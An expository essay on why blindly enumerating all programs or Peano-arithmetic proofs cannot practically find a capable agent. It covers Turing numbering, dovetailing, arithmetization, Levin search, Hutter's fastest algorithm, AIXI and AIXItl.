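# Enumerating all programs or proofs to find a capable agent: why it fails in practice and what learning adds

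## Programs, proofs and the idea of searching all of them

A computer program is a finite string of symbols, and a short procedure can list every such string, starting with the one-symbol strings, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. The list therefore includes any program that could act competently across a wide range of tasks. Blind enumeration searches for such a program by trying the strings in a fixed order, usually by length, without using earlier results to choose what to try next. A related proposal is to enumerate proofs instead. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, can describe every computation, so a list of all its theorems would eventually include descriptions of the workings of any agent that a computer can run.

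Both proposals correctly describe what the lists contain. But finding the agent in a list also requires a way to recognise it and enough computing time to reach it.

### Programs as numbers

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed how to write any computing machine as a whole number. His machines read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what each machine does next. He wrote the rules in six letters, separated them with semicolons and replaced the seven signs with the digits 1 to 7. The machine that prints 010101… for ever has four rules and becomes a 47-digit number. Counting upwards from 1 eventually reaches every machine. Most of the numbers do not describe a machine, and a search can skip them. Many others describe machines that behave identically. Turing added a rule that had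 no effect to the same machine and got a longer number for the same output. Such rules can be added without limit, so each behaviour occurs in the list infinitely often.

Programs in notations other than Turing's can also be listed, and lecture slides from the University of Washington give the set of all Java programs as an example. A trained neural network can be listed too, because its weights are a finite table of numbers stored to finite precision, and the weights and the code that runs them make one long file. There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary strings shorter than n bits, counting the empty string. A program with a description length of n bits, meaning that it takes n bits to write in the chosen language, therefore comes at place 2ⁿ or later in the list, and each extra bit doubles that earliest possible place.

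Turing's paper also describes a universal machine, which computes the same sequence as any other machine when given that machine's description at the start of its tape. A searcher can therefore run every entry in the list on one fixed computer instead of building new hardware for each.

### Proofs and theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is a formula that has a proof.

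PA fits this definition, although it has infinitely many axioms. A few specify how zero, the next number, addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There is one such axiom for each property the language can express, and checking whether a sentence has this form is routine.

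Listing the theorems of PA takes no mathematical insight. A program generates all finite strings in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line of every string that passes. This does not provide a way to find out whether a given statement is a theorem. Suber's *Gödel's Proof* warns against confusing proofs with theorems, because systems of this strength have an effective test for being a proof but usually lack one for being a theorem. A machine can decide membership of a set exactly when some machine can list the set with its shortest members first (Har-Peled and Parthasarathy, 2009, *Dovetailing and non-deterministic Turing machines*). The program lists PA's theorems in order of proof length, and no procedure can sort the whole output by theorem length. A very short theorem may have an enormous proof and turn up arbitrarily late, so a statement's absence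 so far is no evidence that it will never appear.

### Programs that never stop

A search that runs each program to its end before starting the next gets stuck at the first program that runs forever. Such programs can't all be filtered out beforehand, because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Turing proved this for the closely related question of whether a machine will keep printing digits forever or eventually stop printing them.

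Suppose a checker could always tell whether a machine prints digits for ever. Then someone could build a machine H that goes through all numbered machines in order, uses the checker to pick out those that print for ever, and copies the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Every stage finishes, so H prints for ever and eventually reaches its own number. If H is the hundredth such machine, it has to find its own hundredth digit by running itself up to that digit, which leads back to the same instruction, so the digit never appears. H would have to print for ever and also get stuck, so the checker cannot exist. A similar argument rules out a general procedure for telling whether a program halts.

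Dovetailing avoids the need for a filter. The searcher runs one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and adds a new program in every round:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

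Only finitely many programs are running at any time, yet every step of every program is eventually run. *Enumerability Reduction*, a set of Rose-Hulman course slides, makes this point about the same schedule. Step j of program i falls in round i + j − 1. If programs 1 and 2 loop for ever and program 3 produces an answer at its second step, the answer arrives in round 4, as the ninth step of the whole computation. A search that had to finish program 1 first would never reach program 3.

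Har-Peled and Parthasarathy also give a cruder version with the same effect. At stage i, it runs the first i candidates from the beginning for i steps each. If none succeeds, it starts again with i + 1. This repeats a lot of work but avoids keeping half-finished runs in memory.

Dovetailing matters when nobody knows in advance how long a successful program will need to run. If a time limit is fixed beforehand, the searcher can run the candidates one by one and stop each at the limit.

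### What counts as a capable agent

An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action in response. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a widely used standard for how capable such a program is in 2007, writing that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still takes that sentence as one of its main definitions. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* does not count the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment as intelligence. This exclusion is essential when searching for a capable agent, because otherwise a program that merely stores the right moves for a single known task would count as a success.

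The formal version of the definition uses an agent's expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate that for a real program, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure's major downside. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a workable substitute, which is to run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the scores. Adding a pass mark and a time limit turns this into a test, meaning a procedure that runs a candidate within the limit and accepts or rejects it. A capable agent is then a program that maps observations to actions and passes a stated test of performance over many tasks within a stated time limit.

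A search for a capable agent needs a time limit, because an unlimited test would never reject a candidate that computes forever before making its first move. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats resource limits as superfluous or simply wrong in a definition of intelligence. That may be right if the aim is only to define intelligence.

### Containing, recognising, affording

"Enumeration would find a capable agent" combines three claims. The first is that the list contains such an agent. The second is that some procedure would reach the agent and identify it. The third is that this procedure would finish with the computing power available.

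Any capable agent that a computer can run is a program, so it is in the list of all programs. But this doesn't help anyone find it. Each entry is identified by its number, and in Turing's scheme the number is the program itself written in digits, so anyone who knows the agent's number already has the agent. Someone who only counts through the list will pass the agent without noticing, because its number doesn't stand out. For example, nothing about the 47-digit number of Turing's small machine distinguishes it from the numbers around it.

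Recognition therefore needs a test that a machine can carry out. No finite run could confirm that an agent "behaves well in every situation it will ever meet", so that criterion cannot be the test. Given a test that always finishes, a searcher that tries candidates in order must reach a capable agent after finitely many of them, provided that one exists. If none exists, the search goes on for ever without ever showing that none exists.

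Searching through proofs instead of programs still requires a test. A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is useful for finding an agent. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) shows that Peano arithmetic can represent every computable function, and a test with a time limit is a computable function. So for every program that passes, "program number n passes this test" is a theorem. But somebody has to write the test before anyone knows which theorem to look for.

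Neither of the other claims implies that the search is practical, because "finitely many steps" can still be too many to run. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) observes that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the real question is which are feasible. His example is the search for a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can in principle go through all 2ⁿ bit strings and check each one. At n = 1,000, he writes, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. The procedure is therefore useless at that length, even though the checker works perfectly and the guarantee is sound.

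A lookup table is another example of this gap. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) considers a table that holds an answer to every possible question after every possible preceding conversation. Such a table would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and would need only one lookup per reply. The table is a finite string, so it is in the list, but even for conversations of modest length it would need more space than the observable universe has.

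Enumerating all programs or proofs takes too much computation to be practical, but this does not show that capable agents are out of reach. Other methods of finding them examine far fewer candidates.

### Searching with structure, and learning

Structured search uses knowledge of the problem to decide what to try next. People supply that knowledge by writing rules that order and prune the candidates. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described problem solving as generating possible solutions one after another until one satisfies a test, as enumeration does. They added that a system with some control over the order should arrange it so that actual solutions are likely to appear early. A search can also use partial results to rule out many candidates at once. A Sudoku player who sees two sevens in a row abandons that partial grid without trying any of the ways to fill the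 remaining squares. The Logic Theorist of 1956, an early structured search program, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's attempt to systematise logic, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

Learning from data gets much of that knowledge from examples and earlier attempts. One way is to adjust the proposal distribution, the probabilities with which a search method generates its candidates, so that pieces which worked on past problems come up sooner on the next. Hutter (2007) reports in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that universal search, which runs all programs in parallel with unequal shares of time, is "not applicable in this form", and that its first practical variants used a modest version of this idea, reusing subroutines from earlier, simpler problems. Gradient descent, the usual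 way to train a neural network, departs further from enumeration. It keeps a single candidate, measures its error on examples, and changes all its numerical weights by small steps in the direction that most reduces the error. Each step uses the size of the error and an estimate of which way to move each weight, whereas a blind search gets only one bit from each candidate, accept or reject, and doesn't use rejections to choose the next one.

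How much that difference matters depends on questions that the definitions alone cannot settle. How can axioms about addition and multiplication describe the run of a program? What is the best guarantee available for a search through all programs, and how long would such a search take to reach a program as long as a capable agent is likely to be? Must a much faster search exist, given that evolution produced capable animals without trying everything? What would the search produce, given that the first program to pass a test need not be one that anybody wanted? If learned guesses and gradient descent do avoid the long search, why do they work, where do they fail, and would drawing a network's weights at random until a draw fits the training data have found the same networks, given enough time?

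## How Peano arithmetic contains every computation

The language of PA has symbols for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and equality, and logical words such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". It has no symbols for programs, machines or time, so a statement about a program must be translated into a statement about whole numbers before PA can prove it. Gödel introduced the method for this, called arithmetization, in 1931. It encodes each step of a computation as a number and the whole run as one larger number. Addition and multiplication are then enough to check that the larger number describes a genuine run.

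### The axioms

The version of PA that Oberhoff uses consists of the seven rules below plus induction from each number to the next. "Sx" stands for the next number after x, so 2 is SS0.

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Zero is not the next number after anything | Sx ≠ 0 |
| Different numbers have different next numbers | if Sx = Sy, then x = y |
| Every number except zero is the next number after some number | x = 0, or x = Sy for some y |
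| Adding zero changes nothing | x + 0 = x |
| Adding the number after y gives the number after x + y | x + Sy = S(x + y) |
| Multiplying by zero gives zero | x × 0 = 0 |
| Multiplying by the number after y adds one more x | x × Sy = x + (x × y) |

The seven rules are enough to do sums. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0. The first two steps use the rule for adding the next number, and the last uses the rule for adding zero.

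Without induction, the seven rules form a much weaker system called Robinson arithmetic. Oberhoff notes that it can't even prove that x + y always equals y + x. It can still work out any particular sum, which is all that a record of a computation requires.

### From a run to a number

A small program can double its input using two counters. The left counter starts at the input and the right one at 0. At each step the program takes 1 from the left counter and adds 2 to the right one, and it halts when the left counter reaches 0. On input 2 the counters go from (2, 0) to (1, 2) to (0, 4), so the output is 4.

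The state of this program at any moment is a pair of numbers. Cantor's pairing function turns each pair (p, q) into its own single number, (p + q)(p + q + 1)/2 + q. The three states become 3, 8 and 14. The explainer *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* uses the same function to define data structures inside arithmetic.

A Turing machine's state consists of the rule it has reached, its position on the tape and the symbols on the tape. The symbols become a number if we read them as digits. The notes for *lecture 19* of a course at Trinity College Dublin use the digits 1, 2 and 3 but no 0, so each number matches exactly one list of symbols. For example, 2026 stands for the list 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1. Pairing then combines the tape, the position and the rule into one code.

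The run of the doubling program is now the list 3, 8, 14. Repeated pairing could join these three numbers into one, but a run on a larger input has more states, while a formula has a fixed number of variables. The formula needs a single coding that works for lists of every length. Gödel's beta function provides one by using remainders. Given two numbers a and b, entry i of the list (counting from 0) is the remainder on dividing a by 1 + (i + 1)b. For this run, a = 983 and b = 6 work:

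| Entry | Counters | Code of the state | Divisor | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 3 | 7 | 983 = 140 × 7 + 3 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 8 | 13 | 983 = 75 × 13 + 8 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 14 | 19 | 983 = 51 × 19 + 14 |

Pairing 983 with 6 gives 489,561, so that one number codes the whole run.

Suitable values of a and b exist for every finite list. Let m be at least as large as the length of the list and every entry in it, and let b be the product of all the numbers from 1 to m. Then no two of the divisors share a prime factor. A prime that divided two of them would also divide their difference, which is b times some number smaller than the length of the list. That smaller number is a factor of b, so the prime would also divide b, which is impossible because each divisor is 1 more than a multiple of b. Since no two divisors share a prime factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a number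 a that leaves any remainders we choose.

### From the number to a theorem

"The doubling program outputs y on input x" now becomes a statement about numbers. There are numbers a, b and k such that:

- entry 0 is the code of (x, 0);
- for every i below k, entry i is the code of some pair (p + 1, q), and entry i + 1 is the code of (p, q + 2);
- entry k is the code of (0, y).

Each phrase can be written using addition and multiplication. "r is the code of (p, q)" means that 2r = (p + q)(p + q + 1) + 2q. "Entry i is r" means that r is smaller than the divisor d = 1 + (i + 1)b, and that a = cd + r for some c.

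The proof of the statement for x = 2 and y = 4 uses a = 983, b = 6 and k = 2. The divisions in the table establish the three entries. The codes are right because 2 × 3 = 2 × 3 + 0, 2 × 8 = 3 × 4 + 4, and 2 × 14 = 4 × 5 + 8. For i = 0 and i = 1, the only values below 2, the counters change as the program requires. Each of these steps concerns sums and products of particular numbers, so the axioms prove it as they proved 2 + 2 = 4, although writing 983 takes 983 copies of S. The last line of the proof replaces the particular numbers with "there are numbers a, b and k".

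The same pattern covers every program. *The Characterization of Computation via Predicates* (Maia, 2023) gives a single formula in which the program's number e is a variable. The formula is true when there is a sequence that starts with a tape holding the input x, proceeds from each entry to the next by one step of machine e, and ends in a halted state with output y. Anyone who would rather not work with Turing machines can first build a more convenient language. *Peano arithmetic is enough, because Peano arithmetic encodes computation* (btilly, 2025) describes how to begin constructing the programming language Lisp from the Peano axioms.

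### Why every halting run has a proof

If program e halts on input x with output y, then PA proves the statement "e outputs y on input x". This is a special case of Σ₁-completeness, the theorem that PA proves every true statement of the form "there is a number that passes this check", where the check only involves looking through numbers up to a stated bound.

The proof generalises the doubling example. PA can evaluate any sum or product of particular numbers. It can also prove that any two distinct numbers are unequal, by removing an S from each side until one side is 0. A condition on "every i below n" splits into n separate cases, because PA proves that the only numbers below n are 0, 1, …, n − 1. So PA can settle any check with a stated bound. If a halting run exists, some particular number codes it. PA can verify that this number codes a halting run, and therefore proves that such a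 run exists. The forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, by cousin_it, calls this a "long and boring proof".

None of this uses induction, so Robinson arithmetic is enough. The Open Logic Project textbook states that a function is representable in Robinson arithmetic if and only if it is computable. "Representable" means that one formula describes the function and that, for each input, the system proves which output is correct and that no other is. A commenter on cousin_it's post says that an even weaker theory, Robinson's R, would also be enough.

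Ruling out other outputs takes some care in a weak system, because its axioms also hold in "nonstandard" structures, which contain extra objects larger than every ordinary number. One of those objects could count as the code of a run that ends with a different output. Maia avoids this by using the smallest code of a halting run. If the program really halts, that code is an ordinary number and gives the correct output.

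The theorem also needs a converse, because a list that mixed true and false records would be of little use. PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, so any program that PA proves to halt does halt. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. In a comment under the post *Incompleteness ex machina* on his blog, Aaronson (2018) gives the example of adding to the standard axioms of set theory the assumption that they are inconsistent. The enlarged theory is presumably still consistent, but it proves that a search for a contradiction in the original axioms halts, when that search would actually run forever.

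### What incompleteness leaves open

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. This doesn't exclude any capable agent from the list, because if PA can neither prove nor disprove that a particular program halts, that program runs for ever.

PA can prove that many such programs never halt. For instance, if a program returns to exactly the same state as before, PA can prove by induction that it will repeat the same loop forever. But suppose a program searches through all of PA's proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this program never halts, but PA cannot prove that. Such a proof would amount to a proof of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

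This also explains why no procedure can decide which statements are theorems of PA. The programs that PA proves halt are exactly the ones that do halt, so a procedure for deciding theorems would also decide which programs halt, and no procedure can do that. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* points out that the reverse holds too. A procedure for deciding halting could tell whether a statement is a theorem by checking whether a program that searches all of PA's proofs for that statement, and stops if it finds one, ever halts. The two problems are therefore equally hard.

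An agent that returns an action for an observation has halted on it, so PA proves the matching record. PA may be unable to prove a general claim about the same agent, even if it proves every instance, and Goodstein sequences illustrate this gap. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the sequence continues with 26, 41 and 60.

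Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. A program that follows the sequence until it reaches 0 therefore halts for every starting number, and PA proves each case separately. But PA cannot prove the general theorem, as Dubuque explains in *Bill Dubuque on the Goodstein Theorem*. He also gives the length of the sequence from 4 as about 10^121,210,695 steps. The step-by-step proof for that case exists mathematically, but nobody could write it out.

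PA might prove every response an agent gives and still fail to prove that the agent always responds. This doesn't matter for the search, because a test with a time limit always stops, so PA proves every pass.

Some people go further and conclude from Gödel's work that human mathematicians can recognise truths beyond any formal system, so no program could equal them. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of this view. Aaronson replies that mathematicians are not absolutely certain that their unproved axioms are consistent either, and that an AI "would merely need to be as good as humans or better". That reply is enough here, whatever one thinks about human insight, because an agent can pass a test of performance without being infallible.

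### What a theorem about an agent records

If x codes everything an agent has observed so far and y codes its next action, then the theorem "program e outputs y on input x" records one response. The complete list of theorems includes one like this for every program and every input on which that program halts. The doubling program alone has infinitely many, one for each number. The theorems about a program that always turns left have the same form as those about a capable agent, and nothing in them shows which program is more worth having.

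The list contains the agent, but only in a very weak sense. Each record includes the number e, so a reader who picked out the right record could copy the program from it. But PA also proves n = n for every number n, so the agent's number already appears in a theorem unrelated to computing.

Unlike the bare number, the records contain correct information about what each program does. Oberhoff describes how to use them to run program e on input x by going through all possible strings until one proves that e outputs some particular y, and then reading off y. This works, but the searcher has to supply e, and anyone who has e can run it directly with far less computation.

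### The cost of pointing to an entry

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story *The Library of Babel* describes a library of every possible book with 410 pages, 40 lines to a page, and about 80 characters to a line, written in an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 1,312,000 characters per book and 25^1,312,000 different books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library contains a true catalogue of itself and an enormous number of false ones. If programs are suitably encoded in those 25 symbols, it also contains every program short enough to fit in a book.

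Suppose the librarians shelved the books in alphabetical order and numbered them in base 25. Each book's call number would be its text with the letters read as digits, so it would need up to 1,312,000 digits, one for each character. In binary, the call number and the book both come to about 6.1 million bits. The story mentions a proposal to get around this by first consulting a book B that gives book A's location, and before that a book C that gives B's location, and so on without end, but each new book is as hard to find as the last.

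A cleverer numbering would not help much. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ strings shorter than n bits, so no numbering can give every program a number shorter than the program itself. Fewer than one program in 500 can have a number that is shorter by 10 bits or more. A numbering can give short numbers to a few programs, but someone has to choose those programs beforehand.

Listing the theorems of PA doesn't reduce the information needed to specify an agent either. Anyone who knows a record's place in the list can run the listing program up to that place and read off e, so the place and the listing program together describe the agent. The place therefore takes at least as many bits to write as the agent's shortest description, minus a fixed allowance for the listing program. It will usually take many more, because the list is ordered by proof length and the step-by-step proof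 of a record has to work through the program's whole run. "The first record about program e" is a shorter reference, but it includes e.

A few programs have short descriptions even though they are much longer than their tests. "The first program in the list that passes this test" picks out one program, and the phrase needs only a few more bits than the test itself. A short test could therefore identify an agent whose code would fill many of Borges's books. But getting a working program from the phrase requires running the search, which uses computing time to recover the information that the phrase leaves out.

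## Universal search: enumeration that is guaranteed to succeed

Dovetailing always finds a program that passes the test, if there is one, but it is slow because it gives every program it has started the same share of time. In a list of all bit strings, a 40-bit program starts in round 2⁴⁰ or later. By then the computer has run about 6 × 10²³ steps, even if the program needs only 1,000. Leonid Levin published a better schedule in 1973. His universal search, also called Levin search, halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. It finishes a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps after about 10¹⁵ steps in total.

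### Sharing out the time

A program of l bits should get a 2^(−l) share of the computer's time. This can't work if every bit string counts as a program, because there are 2^l strings of l bits. The strings of any one length would use up all the time, and there are infinitely many lengths.

A prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, solves the problem. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

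The shares in a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality. Tossing a fair coin forever, and writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, produces a sequence that begins with a given l-bit program with probability 2^(−l), which is that program's share. Two different programs can't both begin the same sequence, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which a prefix-free code rules out. These events therefore exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

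We can put any programming language into this form by writing each program's length in front of it. We can mark where the length ends by writing each of its binary digits twice and then adding 01. For example, the length of a 40-bit program is 101000 in binary, which takes 14 bits to encode this way, so the program grows to 54 bits. All the lengths below include these extra bits.

### The search in phases

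*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that runs on an ordinary computer, one program at a time. In phase i, the search runs every program of at most i bits from the beginning. A program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps, which must cover both producing an answer and checking it. If an answer passes the check, the search stops. Otherwise, phase i + 1 begins and every program's step limit doubles.

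Suppose a solver A is l(A) bits long and needs T steps, including the check. By the Kraft inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. A succeeds in the first phase where 2^(i−l(A)) is at least T, or equivalently where 2^i is at least 2^l(A) × T. Since 2^i doubles with each phase, it is less than 2 × 2^l(A) × T in that first successful phase. All the phases up to and including this one take fewer than 2 × 2^i steps, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^l(A) × T steps.

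Chedid gives a factor of 2 instead of 4, but his proof assumes that the last allowance is exactly what A needs. If the computer could run all the programs side by side at fixed speeds, the factor would disappear and A would finish after 2^l(A) × T steps.

Here is the bound for two solvers that both need 1,000 steps:

| | 10-bit solver | 40-bit solver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 × 10¹² |
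| 2^l(A) × T | 1.02 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| First phase that allows 1,000 steps | 20 | 50 |
| Most steps the phases can take | 2.1 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The extra 30 bits make the search about a billion times longer, although the solver itself runs no longer than before.

The search doesn't require knowing A, its length or its running time. The bound holds for every solver, so the solver with the smallest 2^l × T sets the limit. A 20-bit solver that takes 1,000 steps is about as easy to find as a 10-bit solver that takes a million.

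The search time depends on the length of the program that produces the answer, which can be much shorter than the answer itself. For example, a short program might train a large neural network by having it play a game against itself. The program's length would not include the network's weights, but T would include the whole training run.

The factor 2^l(A) doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so if A solves every puzzle of some kind, universal search solves them all within the same multiple of A's time. Computer scientists call this "optimal up to a constant factor". Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2021) that Andrey Kolmogorov, whose work had inspired the result, found this kind of optimality too abstract.

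Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" yet can prove hard theorems, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Such a method would need a language that wastes almost no bits, because each wasted bit doubles the time. He thinks brains have such a language but calls this "just a feeling". His argument is a good reason to believe that efficient guessing is possible, but it doesn't make a search through programs in an ordinary language any faster, because human guessing draws on a long evolution and years of learning.

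### The need for a quick check

Universal search has to check every answer its programs produce, so it only works well when checking is fast. Factoring a large number suits it, because multiplying the proposed factors quickly shows whether they are right. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) as a case that doesn't suit it, because the only way Hutter knew to check a proposed product took about as long as computing the product with a fast method.

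Testing an agent is slow. A test with 1,000 tasks of a million steps each adds a billion steps to T, even if the agent decides instantly. An agent may also pass a task once by luck, so tests have to be repeated. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) adds a term to Levin's measure for the number of repetitions needed to establish, with a stated confidence, that a candidate is good enough.

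For some goals, trying out candidates is impractical. If the goal is to maximize reward over a robot's whole life, measuring one candidate can use up that life, as Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *The New AI*. A searcher with such a goal might instead try to prove that a candidate is good.

### Hutter's search for proofs

Hutter's algorithm uses proofs to find fast programs. It starts with an exact description of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and an input x. Three processes then run at the same time:

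- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all the proofs of a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same output as the slow program, and that p's running time never exceeds a limit computed by a second program t. It adds each such pair to a list.
- Process B gets 10% and computes the limits in the list for the input x, giving less time to longer pairs. It keeps track of the program with the lowest limit so far.
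- Process C gets 80% and runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8, switching whenever B has found a faster one. When a program finishes, C prints its output and everything stops.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the proven limit on p's running time. The 5 comes from process C. Its doubling runs can waste up to three quarters of its steps, so it needs up to 4 × t(x) steps, and it gets only 80% of the time.

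The large factor is now in the constants. The constant d is 40 × 2^(combined length of p and t), but it multiplies only the time to compute the limit, which is usually short. The constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits, because process A must go through all the shorter proofs first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c has more than 300 digits.

Because c doesn't depend on x, it becomes negligible on large enough inputs. Levin search multiplies the running time by 2^l(A) on every input, so it adds more time the harder the input is. In Hutter's algorithm, c is the time spent finding the proof, and the algorithm can keep its list of proven programs for later inputs. For example, if someone could prove that a much faster way to multiply matrices works, the algorithm would already be multiplying huge matrices in at most about five times that method's running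 time, before anyone had discovered it. But c can have 300 digits, and no real input is large enough to make that negligible.

Manuel Blum discovered that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs. Restricting the search to programs whose correctness and speed can be proved also avoids this difficulty, because Hutter's guarantee compares his algorithm only with those programs.

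The algorithm itself is not in that group, because a proof of its correctness within the formal system would also prove that system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Hutter notes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. "Find a capable agent" is poorly specified until someone defines what the agent should do in a world that nobody has described to it.

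### AIXI

Hutter had already proposed such a definition in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which tries to get as much reward as possible from an unknown environment. AIXI treats every program q as a possible environment that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. It discards the programs that don't reproduce everything it has seen so far, and gives each remaining one a weight of 2^(−l(q)), so that simpler environments count for more. The value of a policy p, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is

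V(p) = the sum over all remaining q of 2^(−l(q)) × (the future reward of p in environment q).

AIXI takes the action that the policy with the highest value would take.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 5 bits and one of 8, and the agent has one action left. In the 5-bit environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the 8-bit environment, the left gives nothing and the right gives 10. The weighted reward is then 1/32, or 8/256, for the left button and 10/256 for the right. AIXI presses the right button, although it assigns the 5-bit environment eight times the probability of the other.

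In reality, infinitely many programs remain, and no procedure can tell in general which of them will ever produce their next output. AIXI is therefore a definition that no computer can run. Hutter's later paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) described the weaker hope that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that even this fails for AIXI as usually defined. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and ever more accurate estimates may never reveal the tie. The guesses do eventually settle for a version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

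### AIXItl

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run, given enough time. It considers only policies that take at most t steps per action and are at most l bits long. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects the more obvious design, which keeps AIXI's formula but restricts the sum to short and fast environments, because the resulting agent is only guaranteed to beat agents that work through every possible future by brute force. A brute-force agent plays chess very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

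AIXItl runs all the short, fast policies and follows the best one at each moment. Nobody can compute a policy's expected future reward, V(p), exactly, so to compare policies, Hutter has each one print an estimate w of its own future reward along with its action. A bad policy could print a huge number, so AIXItl only admits a policy if there is a proof that its w never exceeds V(p) after any history.

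Policies with such proofs exist. A program can run a procedure that approximates the best achievable value from below, stop it after a fixed number of steps, and print the value reached. That value is never too high, and more steps bring it closer to the true one.

In a one-time set-up, AIXItl writes out all 2^L bit strings of length L and checks whether each one proves that some program's estimates are never too high. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. It then limits each program to t steps per action, and a program that goes over the limit gets an estimate of 0 for that turn.

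After that, AIXItl repeats the same cycle for every action. It runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, takes the action from the program with the highest estimate, and receives the next observation and reward. The selected program can differ from cycle to cycle.

Checking one proof takes on the order of L² steps, so the set-up takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps. Each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, because up to about 2^l programs run for t steps each. With l = 40 and t = 1,000, that is about 10¹⁵ steps per action. The set-up takes far more, because the statement to be proved contains the whole program, so L must be larger than l, and it is usually much larger. Even L = 100 would mean about 10³⁴ steps before the first action. The program for AIXItl is tiny, because it only has to contain the instructions above and the three limits.

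Hutter proved that after every possible history, AIXItl's winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any policy that stays within the limits and has a proof, at most L bits long, that it never overestimates its own value. Because of these proofs, the winning estimate is also a lower bound on the value of the program that printed it, if that program stayed in control.

This is weaker than the claim that AIXItl performs at least as well as any agent of its size and speed, in ways that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges. A policy that plays very well but always prints 0 will lose to a worse policy that can justify a higher number. A program that takes over partway through another program's plan may be unable to continue it, just as a chess player may struggle to finish someone else's game.

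Some policies may also print estimates that are never too high, even though no proof of this exists or the shortest proof is very long. Such a proof has to cover all possible histories, unlike the record of a finite test, so incompleteness can exclude a good policy.

AIXItl is an explicit construction of an agent by enumerating proofs and programs. It shows that the idea in the opening section can be made exact in only a few steps, given a formal definition of good performance.

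### How much the guarantee is worth

Many researchers object that these theorems have little bearing on real problems. Schmidhuber, whose grant funded much of Hutter's work, writes that the optimality of Levin's and Hutter's searches can look like an "academic exercise". A result that ignores constants does not distinguish a solver that takes a second from one that takes 10³⁰⁰ years.

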